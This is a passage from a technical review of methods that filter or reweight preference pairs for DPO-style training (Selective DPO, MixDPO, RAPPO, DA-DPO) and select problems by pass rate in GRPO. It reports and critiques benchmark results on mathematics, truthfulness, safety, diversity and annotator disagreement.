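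Pang and colleagues argue that pairs with small rating gaps are a problem for DPO. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 random pairs from each. Both AlpacaEval 2 win rates fell from the easiest group (largest gaps) to the hardest (smallest gaps). On the hard pairs, the training loss also fell more slowly, and the model separated preferred from rejected responses less well. Training length can't explain these differences because each run used the same number of pairs. However, the results show only that the model learns less from small-gap pairs, not that they do harm.

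A smaller experiment, which comes closer to measuring harm, used 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same rating, so the ratings gave no basis for preferring either one. DPO on these pairs lowered the raw win rate of Llama-3-8B from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were good and to 7.6% when both were bad. The win rate of Mistral-7B rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively. Ambiguous pairs can therefore make a model worse under DPO, though they did so for only one of the two models.

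MixDPO, trained on all of UltraFeedback, reached length-controlled win rates of 14.4% on Llama-3-8B and 7.7% on Mistral-7B, compared with 9.4% and 5.1% for DPO. Pang and colleagues argue that the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers. But MixDPO's raw win rate on Llama-3-8B is 22 points above its length-controlled one, a gap as large as Selective DPO's. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% with Llama-3-8B, almost 4 points below both DPO and Selective DPO, while the three methods were level with Mistral-7B.

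Pang and colleagues' comparison with simple discarding is the most direct evidence on whether to remove difficult pairs. After the same DPO stage on Llama-3-8B, they either stopped (discarding the difficult pairs), continued with DPO on those pairs, or switched to imitation. Switching to imitation gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, but a slightly lower raw win rate. They also found that sorting the pairs from easy to difficult helped, whereas Gao and colleagues found that order mattered little.

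This suggests that the model can still learn from the chosen responses in difficult pairs. But the benefit depends heavily on the threshold, as these results for Llama-3-8B show.

| Training | Pairs used for imitation | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 0 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| MixDPO, τ = 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| MixDPO, τ = 1 | 18,653 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| MixDPO, τ = 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
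| Imitation of all chosen responses | about 61,000 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

When half of the pairs are used for imitation, the model's raw win rate is far below the 10.2% of its SFT starting point. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are evidently poor for large amounts of imitation, perhaps because many come from weak models. So a small amount of imitation at the end of training may help for a reason unrelated to difficulty, such as restoring a style that DPO had distorted.

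To test robustness to rating errors, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs and imitation used the next hardest. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO. Misplacing a tenth of the data therefore erased the whole gain, though they describe the result as comparable to the baselines. The drop is also evidence against the idea that imitating any small set of responses would be enough. However, the swap changes two things, so the drop could come from running DPO on the hardest pairs or from no longer imitating them. A cleaner control would leave out the hardest pairs and imitate the same number of easier responses.

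Runs that replaced the rating gap with other measures of difficulty had lower length-controlled win rates, at 7.1% with the gap between reward-model scores and 8.8% with the distance between the two responses' embeddings. But these runs also used a tenth of the main run's learning rate, so they are weak evidence about which measure is best.

Pang and colleagues also tried four existing remedies for likelihood displacement on Llama-3-8B, and all did worse than ordinary DPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Adding an imitation term to the loss for every pair lowered the win rate to 4.3%, and two other modified losses gave 4.5% and 4.6%. Discarding the tenth of pairs with the most similar responses, as measured by the CHES score of Razin and colleagues, gave 8.1%, and discarding half gave 6.2%. If displacement caused most of the harm on UltraFeedback, at least some of these remedies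 should have helped. The evidence is limited because one team tested all four as competitors to its own method, but it is consistent with Razin and colleagues' view that displacement does little damage in general instruction-following.

### RAPPO

Instead of ranking the whole dataset in advance, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, remove pairs from each batch as training proceeds. Their method, RAPPO, changes an ordinary DPO step as follows:

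1. For each pair in the batch, divide the starting model's probability of the chosen response by its probability of the rejected one.
2. Call the pair unaligned if this ratio is at or below a threshold τ, usually 1.
3. Rank the unaligned pairs by their current loss and drop the q pairs with the highest loss.
4. Update the model on the rest of the batch.

RAPPO drops a pair only if the starting model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one and the model in training still has a high loss on the pair. All DPO losses start out equal, so ranking pairs by loss is informative only after some training. A weakness of the first condition is that a long chosen response will often have a very low probability relative to the rejected one, however good it is, because the probability of a whole response falls with every added token.

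According to the accompanying theorem, the rule gives the largest expected first-order decrease in the loss (the decrease that a very small update would produce) compared with other ways of selecting pairs, and the lowest variance in that decrease. The theorem also bounds the expected generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on training data and on new data. In the one-parameter model described earlier, dropping pairs that look reversed would speed up learning whether they were mislabelled or unlearnable, so the theorem is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

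In tests of controlled generation, Zhu, Shi and colleagues measured a reward score and the percentage of toxic outputs. The table gives results for batches of 32 pairs and a threshold of 1.

| Method | Largest share dropped | Reward score | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1.551 | 6.30% |
| SimPO | none | 1.554 | 7.49% |
| RAPPO, q = 1 | 3% | 1.663 | 2.64% |
| RAPPO, q = 2 | 6% | 1.679 | 2.60% |
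| RAPPO, q = 4 | 12.5% | 1.681 | 2.28% |
| RAPPO, q = 8 | 25% | 1.643 | not reported |

Dropping a single pair from each batch gave about 85% of the largest gain in reward score. With batches of 16, the best setting was q = 2, which again drops at most an eighth of the batch. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that the worst pairs are at the very end of the ranking. Changing the threshold to 0.8 or 1.2 made almost no difference. The tasks are much narrower than open-ended chat, though, so the best share of pairs to drop may not carry over to UltraFeedback.

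RAPPO was also tested for safety, which most studies of difficulty leave out.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with DPO, RAPPO's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher, at 0.693, and its harmlessness score was 21.0% lower, at 0.357. The researchers present both changes as improvements, which makes sense only if a lower harmlessness score means less harm. If a higher score is better, the filter made the model more helpful but less safe.

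### DA-DPO

*DA-DPO*, the method for models that handle images as well as text, removes nothing and gives each pair its own multiplier for the margin:

b = 1 + w · c + (1 − w) · g

loss = −log σ(b · m)

Here c and g each measure how easy the pair is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of c comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The value of g comes from the gap between the log-probabilities that LLaVA, an image-and-text model, assigns to the two responses. The weight w depends on how often each model ranks the training pairs correctly. The multiplier b is therefore close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest.

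The paper describes this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but that is true only later in training. The gradient weight is b · σ(−b · m), which gives these values:

| Scaled margin m | Hardest pair (b = 1) | Easiest pair (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

At first, an easy pair updates the model twice as strongly as a hard one. Once its margin passes 0.88, it updates the model less strongly than a hard pair with the same margin. The model therefore learns the easy pairs quickly and then mostly stops training on them.

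*DA-DPO* compares this reweighting with removing the easiest pairs, rather than the difficult ones. The experiments trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on a set of 180,000 pairs, either reweighted or with the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% removed. On SeedBench, a test of general image understanding, removal lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 50% and 52%, while reweighting raised it to 64.8%. On GQA, which tests visual reasoning, removal raised accuracy from 45.3% to between 53% and 56%, and reweighting raised it to 59.8%. The paper attributes the weaker results of removal to the loss of useful and varied data. Removing difficult pairs could have the same effect, but the experiments did not test that.

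Part of the gain comes from a larger β. The DPO baseline used a β of 0.1, while *DA-DPO* used 0.2 and then multiplied it by up to 2. On AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, reweighting cut the share of answers with hallucinations from 35.7% to 28.0%, but ordinary DPO with a β of 0.3 reached 29.4%. On GQA, raising DPO's β to 0.2 was enough to reach 58.5%. The evidence for reweighting is stronger on SeedBench, where no β tested in the paper brought ordinary DPO above 57.7%.

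Another experiment in the paper split the data into quarters by the gap between the two responses, from the smallest (hardest) to the largest (easiest), and trained a separate model on each with ordinary DPO. On Object HalBench, which counts image descriptions that mention absent objects, the model made this error in 54.7% of its answers before DPO. With CLIP as the measure of difficulty, the rate was 41.3% after training on the hardest quarter and 52.7% after training on the easiest. With LLaVA as the measure, the rate was about 46.5% for both of those quarters, and the second-hardest gave the lowest rate, 42.3%. The paper attributes this to noise in the hardest quarter, including pairs whose "rejected" response was correct.

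Even so, training on the hardest quarter reduced these errors under both measures. The way the pairs were made may explain the contrast with UltraFeedback. The rejected responses came from weakening the image or inserting errors into a good answer, so most labels should be right even when the two responses differ only slightly.

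## What the discarded pairs contain, and what the model loses without them

Selective DPO discards about 30,000 of the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. A model would lose little if nearly all the discarded pairs were errors, but if many were correct examples of arithmetic or translation, it could get worse at those tasks even while its chat scores rose. Gao and colleagues printed nine pairs from the smaller Argilla dataset, including both errors and correct examples, and tested models trained on the filtered data on six standard benchmarks. One model scored less than half as well on mathematics after Selective DPO as it did after ordinary DPO.

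### Nine pairs from the Argilla data

Gao and colleagues ranked the pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k by Mistral-7B's validation loss. They picked three pairs from the easy end, three from near the 60% mark (where the win rate starts to fall), and three from the difficult end.

A model can tell the responses in each of the three easiest pairs apart by style alone, because the rejected response imitates an excited small child, with giggles and bounces. One of the prompts asks for the missing spaces in a sentence about roof railings for cars. The chosen response is the sentence with its spaces restored, while the rejected one squeals and explains that cars have roofs.

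The pairs near the 60% mark need more skill. One is the long addition described at the start. Another is a request for a Filipino translation of a Japanese sentence about prosecutors under investigation. The chosen translation is accurate and the rejected one is close to nonsense, but a model with little ability in Filipino cannot distinguish them. In the third, the premise is that a team of cheerleaders is cheering at a sporting event, and the question is whether cheerleaders are lying down in the locker room. The chosen answer is "no" and the rejected one is that it is impossible to tell. Gao and colleagues consider all three labels correct, but the third is debatable because "no" is right only if the premise and the question describe the same people at the same moment.

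In the most difficult pairs, the chosen response is often the one in the bad style, as in the ferry example. Another prompt quotes advice that people need a passport number to apply for World Cup tickets, and asks whether it follows that they must pay for the tickets. The chosen response opens with "Oh my gosh!" and chats about passports without picking any of the three options. The rejected response is "Yes." Gao and colleagues describe both pairs as mislabelled. Neither response in the ticket pair is good, because the quoted advice does not mention payment and "impossible to say" is arguably the right option.

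The ferry pair may have a different problem. After punctuating the line, the chosen response introduces "a detailed and long answer to this task", but the printed prompt contains no request for one. The model that wrote the response may have received an instruction to answer at length that the dataset omits. A missing instruction to explain things to a child could also account for the giggling. If so, the label might be right for the full prompt, but no model of any size could learn the preference from the incomplete one.

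Nine pairs are too few to estimate the error rate among the discarded pairs. The 60% cut discards about 2,800 Argilla pairs, and the three examples from the difficult end are the most extreme of these. Even if they were a random sample, two errors in three pairs would be compatible with any error rate from about 10% to 99%. Checking 200 random discarded pairs by hand would estimate the rate to within about 7 percentage points.

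Gao and colleagues argue in their main text that difficult pairs are "not necessarily data errors", but in their appendix they describe the most difficult ones as probably mislabelled, different in style or conceptually complex. The examples suggest how both could be true. Errors may be concentrated among the very hardest pairs, while those closer to the cut are demanding but correct. The label-flip test could not detect such a mixture because it reversed the hardest 40% as a block. If this is the pattern, the much smaller cut suggested earlier would remove many of the errors and keep the arithmetic and translation pairs.

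Response length and reward-model margin do not reliably identify the difficult pairs. In the earlier comparison of easy, medium and difficult groups, the difficult pairs had somewhat longer responses and more strongly negative margins, but neither trend was statistically significant. If most of the difficult pairs were obvious errors, the reward model should have scored their rejected responses clearly higher. The weak trend therefore suggests that only a minority are obvious errors, at least of the kind a reward model can detect.

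Pang and colleagues report a clearer relationship on UltraFeedback, where they found a "clear positive correlation" between the rating gaps and the published validation losses for three models. Taken literally, this would mean the pairs with the widest rating gaps were the hardest to learn. But they treat the result as agreement between the two measures, so they may have meant that pairs with wide gaps had low losses.

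### The loss in mathematics

The largest measured drop in accuracy is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Gao and colleagues report the following percentages of correct answers for models trained on UltraFeedback. Selective DPO kept 50% of the pairs, and the other methods kept all.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | WPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
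| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 47.8 | 44.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.7 |

Mistral-7B lost a quarter of its score under ordinary DPO and nearly two-thirds under Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% in Selective DPO raised the score to 28.6%, close to the DPO result but far below the starting model's score.

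The other three models also scored lower than they did with DPO, by 6.1 points for Llama, 2.4 for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so differences of two or three points between models can arise by chance. Llama's drop is larger, but Llama scored even lower with SimPO and WPO, which don't discard any pairs.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for Mistral's collapse. One is that mathematics problems tend to be among the difficult pairs, so the filter removes the examples that would have maintained the model's mathematical skill. The other is that GSM8K requires the final number in a fixed format, and the model trained on filtered data often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the grader did not accept.

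The evidence for the first explanation is indirect. The arithmetic pair near the cut comes from the Argilla data, whereas the models in the table were trained on UltraFeedback. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sort prompts by task, and it classed only 3.6% of UltraFeedback, about 2,200 pairs, as mathematics. If those pairs were spread evenly through the ranking, the extra tenth of the data that restored 14 points would contain only about 220 of them. So few pairs could hardly reteach arithmetic, but they might preserve a model's answer format. The argument would be weaker if mathematics pairs were concentrated just beyond the 50% cut.

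Rescoring the same answers by their last number, whatever the format, would show how much of the loss is in the ability to calculate rather than in formatting. A formatting failure would still be a fault, because the test prompt includes five worked solutions whose format the model could copy. But it is much easier to fix than an inability to calculate.

Pang and colleagues did not find the collapse when they repeated the test. Mistral-7B scored 28.5% with the filter and 30.5% with ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B scored 52.5% with both. All their GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests they used only 200 problems. The standard error would then be about 3 points, too small to explain the difference between 28.5% and 14.5%. Both teams used the same validation losses, so the difference more likely comes from the training settings or the grading than from the choice of pairs.

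Gao and colleagues suggest three remedies: adding an imitation term to the loss, including more mathematics pairs, and using a larger model. The first has some support, because Mistral-7B scored 38.5% both before preference training and after MixDPO, which trains on the difficult pairs by imitation. They base the third on Gemma-2-9B, whose score did not fall. But Qwen-2.5-7B is about the size of Mistral-7B and lost little, so what a model learned in pre-training may matter more than its size.

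### Knowledge, common sense and truthfulness

The filter had much smaller effects on the other five benchmarks. The table gives the score after Selective DPO minus the score after ordinary DPO, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | +2.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| ARC (school science) | +4.1 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
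| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Winograd (resolving ambiguous words) | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | −1.2 | +2.9 | −2.1 | −2.3 |

The models kept their general knowledge. TruthfulQA scores fell for three of the four models, but not consistently enough to attribute the declines to the filter. Mistral-7B scored 57.2% when trained on 60% of the pairs, compared with 53.1% with ordinary DPO. The large drop that Pang and colleagues found for Mistral, described earlier, did not recur with Llama, which gained half a point.

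Pang and colleagues also cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that removing difficult pairs hurts models on trustworthiness tasks. The paper does not quite support this, because the relevant experiment removed pairs according to their safety labels rather than their difficulty, and it measured safety and helpfulness, not truthfulness.

### Safety

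The experiment does show what a model can lose through filtering when a pair carries information about more than one quality. Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset that records for each pair which response is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. They marked the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama-2-7B with supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, then with DPO.

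| Training pairs | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The helpfulness score is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe made the model safer and more helpful. Removing the pairs in which both were safe made it safer still but much less helpful, because those were the only pairs in which helpfulness decided the label. A filter based on the safety gap would drop these safe pairs as ambiguous.

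Developers already use such filters. *Patching LLM Like Software* describes one that keeps a pair only if the two responses have clearly different risk scores and the chosen response meets an absolute safety standard.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) justifies its rule on the grounds that a model should not learn merely to rank one harmful response above another. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for a set of Japanese language models. A judge scores each response for safety from 1 to 5, and the best response to a prompt must score above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. Since the scores are whole numbers, the one-point margin removes only ties. The minimum score removes every prompt to which the model gave no acceptable answer, and these may be the prompts on which it most needs training.

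Whether Selective DPO weakens a model's handling of borderline requests is unknown, because Gao and colleagues ran no safety benchmark.

### Pairs on which people disagree

Some pairs have no single right label because people want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets annotated by several people. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did.

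They then examined samples of these pairs by hand to find the causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreement therefore came from differing preferences, not annotator mistakes. Some of it was about safety. When one prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, some annotators preferred a response that rejected the idea, while others preferred one that answered the question.

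Zhang and colleagues did not test difficulty filters, but the DPO loss suggests how one would affect such pairs. Suppose that 100 pairs each contain a short response and a long one, and that the short one is chosen in 70 of them. A model that fits all 100 learns a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of short responses, which corresponds to a 70% preference. The 70 majority pairs then have a loss of 0.36 and the 30 minority pairs a loss of 1.20. A filter that discards the hardest 30% would leave only the majority pairs, so the final model would learn that everyone prefers short responses, even though the long one was chosen in 30 of the original pairs.

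A standard reward model would not reliably flag these pairs either. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. They identified contested pairs better with a model that predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. Developers could use such a model to separate contested pairs from errors before filtering.

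Most experiments on difficulty use data that cannot show this loss. GPT-4 alone rated UltraFeedback, so there is no record of disagreement, and the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that judge models consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, so the benchmarks could miss the loss as well. Running Selective DPO on MultiPref, which has four judgments per pair, would show how many of the discarded pairs are contested and whose preferences they represent.

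### Variety

*DA-DPO* suggested, based on its experiments, that filtering hurts by making the data less varied. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, measured variety directly for DMAPO, a much stricter filter that selects single responses by agreement between evaluators rather than pairs by difficulty.

In DMAPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model then scored every response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. DMAPO made a small deduction for flaws in reasoning, then kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad example if all were at most 4, provided the scores were also close together. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses passed.

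| Set of responses | Size | Topic clusters covered | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 54,236 | 200 of 200 | 0.842 | 0.382 |
| Random subset | 1,871 | 187 of 200 | 0.827 | 0.401 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 184 of 200 | 0.811 | 0.414 |

Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique, so higher values mean more variety. Self-BLEU measures how much the responses overlap in wording, so lower values mean more variety. By both measures, and by the number of clusters covered, DMAPO's selection was slightly less varied than a random one of the same size. Most of the missing clusters were lost because the set was small. However, a cluster counts as covered even if only one example remains, so the count could hide a sharp fall in rare topics.

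The model's MT-Bench mathematics rating also fell, from 6.45 to 5.70, after training on the selected responses. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness score penalised long derivations and that the data contained few mathematics prompts to begin with. But ordinary DPO on 10,000 unfiltered pairs lowered the rating further, to 4.70, so filtering is not the only possible cause. Each rating is also based on only ten questions.

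### Hard prompts, task mix and languages

In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, the Llama judge rated each prompt from very easy to very hard, and a separate reward model scored both responses. Among pairs whose label matched the reward model's ranking, harder prompts tended to have higher-scoring responses, both chosen and rejected. A filter that removed hard prompts could therefore remove many of the best responses. But because both scores rise together, the trend doesn't show much about whether the preferences themselves are harder to learn.

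Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, define a hard prompt as one on which the model's own answers score badly. The two findings are compatible, because many responses in the audited datasets came from much stronger models. GPT-4 can write an excellent answer to a prompt that a model with 8 billion parameters answers poorly.

The reward model's scores contradicted 20–30% of the labels in four of the five datasets, including UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues removed these pairs, as well as pairs with poorly written prompts, very easy prompts or low-scoring chosen responses. This left 170,000 pairs, mostly from TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets. They later added back about 20,000 pairs, mainly mathematics and code, plus some reasoning problems and requests for information. The table shows the scores of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on each version.

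| Benchmark | TuluDPO, 273,000 pairs | First mixture, 170,000 | Final mixture, 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.8 | 61.5 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 80.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 22.7 | 21.2 | 23.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 67.2 | 65.6 | 69.1 |

The first mixture improved truthfulness but did slightly worse than TuluDPO on the other three benchmarks. Requests for information had shrunk from 38.3% of the data to 31.4%, and reasoning problems from 9.1% to 5.6%. Adding pairs back reversed the losses. The evidence of harm is modest, because each loss is small enough to be chance and the first mixture raised a Qwen model's MATH score by 4.4 points. The results do show that developers can check which tasks a filter removes and restore them while keeping the filter's benefits, a step that Selective DPO doesn't include.

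The filter may be more likely to discard correct pairs in languages other than English because the datasets contain so few of them. Djuhera and colleagues found that 96–99% of the data was English in every dataset except TuluDPO, where about 12% was in other languages, mainly French and German. UltraFeedback would then have about 600 to 2,400 pairs in all other languages combined. The six benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used for knowledge and reasoning are all in English, so they would not detect a loss of skill in Filipino or Japanese.

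## Filtering in published training recipes and in reinforcement learning

Developers who publish their training recipes sometimes state a rule for discarding preference pairs. None of the three recipes below reports a comparison with a model trained without the filter, so these rules are evidence only of what the developers expected to help. The evidence from reinforcement learning is better controlled, because several teams have tested what happens when a model skips the problems it almost never solves.

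### Rules for choosing preference pairs

LLM-jp-4 is a family of two Japanese and English models. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) built separate preference pairs for each model. After SFT, each model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. For most prompts, the score measured helpfulness from 1 to 10. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one. The team kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. To limit length bias, they also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

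The score rule removes prompts at both ends of the difficulty range. It drops a prompt whose four answers score 3, 4, 4 and 5 because the best answer is too poor, and one whose answers score 9, 9, 10 and 10 because the gap is too small. Scores of 4, 6, 8 and 9 produce a pair. The model therefore trains mostly on prompts that it answers well on some attempts and badly on others.

Liu and colleagues wanted pairs with large score differences, but they do not explain their exact thresholds. They used the same thresholds for both models, which left 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the other. The capacity claim would suggest a looser rule for the model with more capacity, but it is unclear which one that is, because the one with more total parameters uses fewer at a time. Liu and colleagues also set β to 0.5, fifty times the value Gao and colleagues use, which may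 limit the damage from any bad pairs that remain.

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cite Gao and colleagues as the basis for part of their filter. They trained models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to transcribe scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. For each of 23,726 pages, they collected four model transcriptions and one reference transcription, and formed every possible pair from the five. A judge model scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000. They kept a pair only if the gap between its two scores was large enough, and the required gap depended on the better score.

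| Better score in the pair | Gap needed to keep the pair |
|---|---|
| Below 800 | Always discarded |
| 800 to 899 | At least 400 |
| 900 or above | At least 200 |

About 21% of the 237,260 candidate pairs remained. Cardoso and colleagues argue that two poor transcriptions give the model contradictory signals, because neither is a good target.

This criterion differs from validation loss. If one transcription scores 700 and the other 100, this filter discards the pair, but Selective DPO would keep it because a model can probably tell which is better. If the scores are 950 and 740 because of small spelling mistakes, this filter keeps the pair, but a weak model might rank it wrongly, in which case Selective DPO would discard it. The judge's scores also don't depend on the model being trained, so the filter cannot adapt to that model's capacity.

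The filter may even keep more pairs from difficult pages than from easy ones. On an easy page, all five transcriptions might score above 900, with no gap as large as 200, so the page would contribute no pairs. On a hard page, the reference might score 980 and the four attempts between 300 and 500. The filter would discard the six pairs of attempts but keep the four pairs that include the reference.

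DPO on the filtered pairs made the models less likely to get stuck repeating the same text. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the number of test pages where this happened fell from five (1.01%) to two (0.40%) out of 496. For Gemma-3-4B, it fell from 80 to 20. But the team had deliberately kept repetitive transcriptions as rejected responses, which alone could explain the improvement. They mention testing the thresholds but give no scores for other thresholds or for unfiltered pairs.

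Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, trained models that handle both images and text, using pairs of responses that the models wrote themselves. In one type of pair, the chosen response comes from the image plus a crop of its most relevant part, and the rejected response comes from the image with that part erased. For each pair, they subtracted the starting model's log-probability for the rejected response from its log-probability for the chosen one. They kept the pairs in the central 95% of these differences, discarding both extremes. The differences seem to be per-token averages, because their reported mean of 0.017 matches the difference between the two responses' average fluency scores.

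This measure describes the model before preference training, whereas the implicit margin describes the change during training. Zhang and colleagues consider pairs with extreme values less effective for training, so they kept the middle 95%, or 5,446 of 5,733 pairs, to remove outliers without losing much data. The filter therefore cut about 2.5% of the pairs from the end where the starting model most favours the rejected response, while Selective DPO cuts 50% of UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues tested the model without each type of pair and without parts of the loss, but not without the filter.

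None of the three filters measures whether the model being trained can learn a pair. The two that use a judge's scores mainly remove ambiguous pairs and pairs without a good answer. Developers could have good reasons to remove both kinds even if the capacity claim were false.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, compares several answers to the same problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives the usual formula for an answer's advantage:

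A = (r − μ) / (s + ε)

Here r is the answer's reward, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers | Mean μ | Standard deviation s | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
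|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

With four correct answers, the model learns to favour those four over the others. If none are correct, every answer's score equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) points out that a model therefore learns nothing from a problem beyond its ability. The same is true of a problem it solves every time. In both cases, only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the method uses one, still influences the update.

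A group with a single correct answer gives that answer a large advantage. This matters when the model reached the right answer by luck.

The chance of getting a mixed group depends on the group's size as well as the problem's difficulty. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of N answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

*CoScale-RL* (2026) uses this formula to explain why reinforcement learning often fails on very hard problems.

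| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed groups, N = 8 | Mixed groups, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts is nearly useless with groups of eight attempts, but the model can learn from it about half the time with groups of 64. Some problems that look too hard for a model may therefore only need more attempts, which take more compute. *CoScale-RL* recommends larger groups with a lower learning rate.

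### Experiments that select problems by pass rate

A problem's pass rate, p, is the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that problems of intermediate difficulty maximise a lower bound on how much the model improves. This fits the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. The method filters problems during training, so the selection changes as the model improves. It gave consistent gains in mathematics, the only subject the paper tested.

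*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that problems of medium difficulty were the most effective at improving Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The study measured difficulty by how many of eight attempts the models got right. The hardest problems helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together gave the best results, better than training on the full dataset.

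A second experiment in the same study used training sets containing only problems that the model had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems to the sets, and the models almost always improved as the sets grew. Hard problems that the model occasionally solved were therefore worth keeping. Training on problems that the model had failed on every attempt gave inconsistent results across models and tests.

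Pikus and colleagues' earlier result, that the hardest tenth of the problems worked best, seems to contradict this. But they compared it mainly with the easiest tenth, which taught the models little, and its advantage over a random tenth was much smaller. The table shows the gains in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Hardest tenth | Random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
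| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

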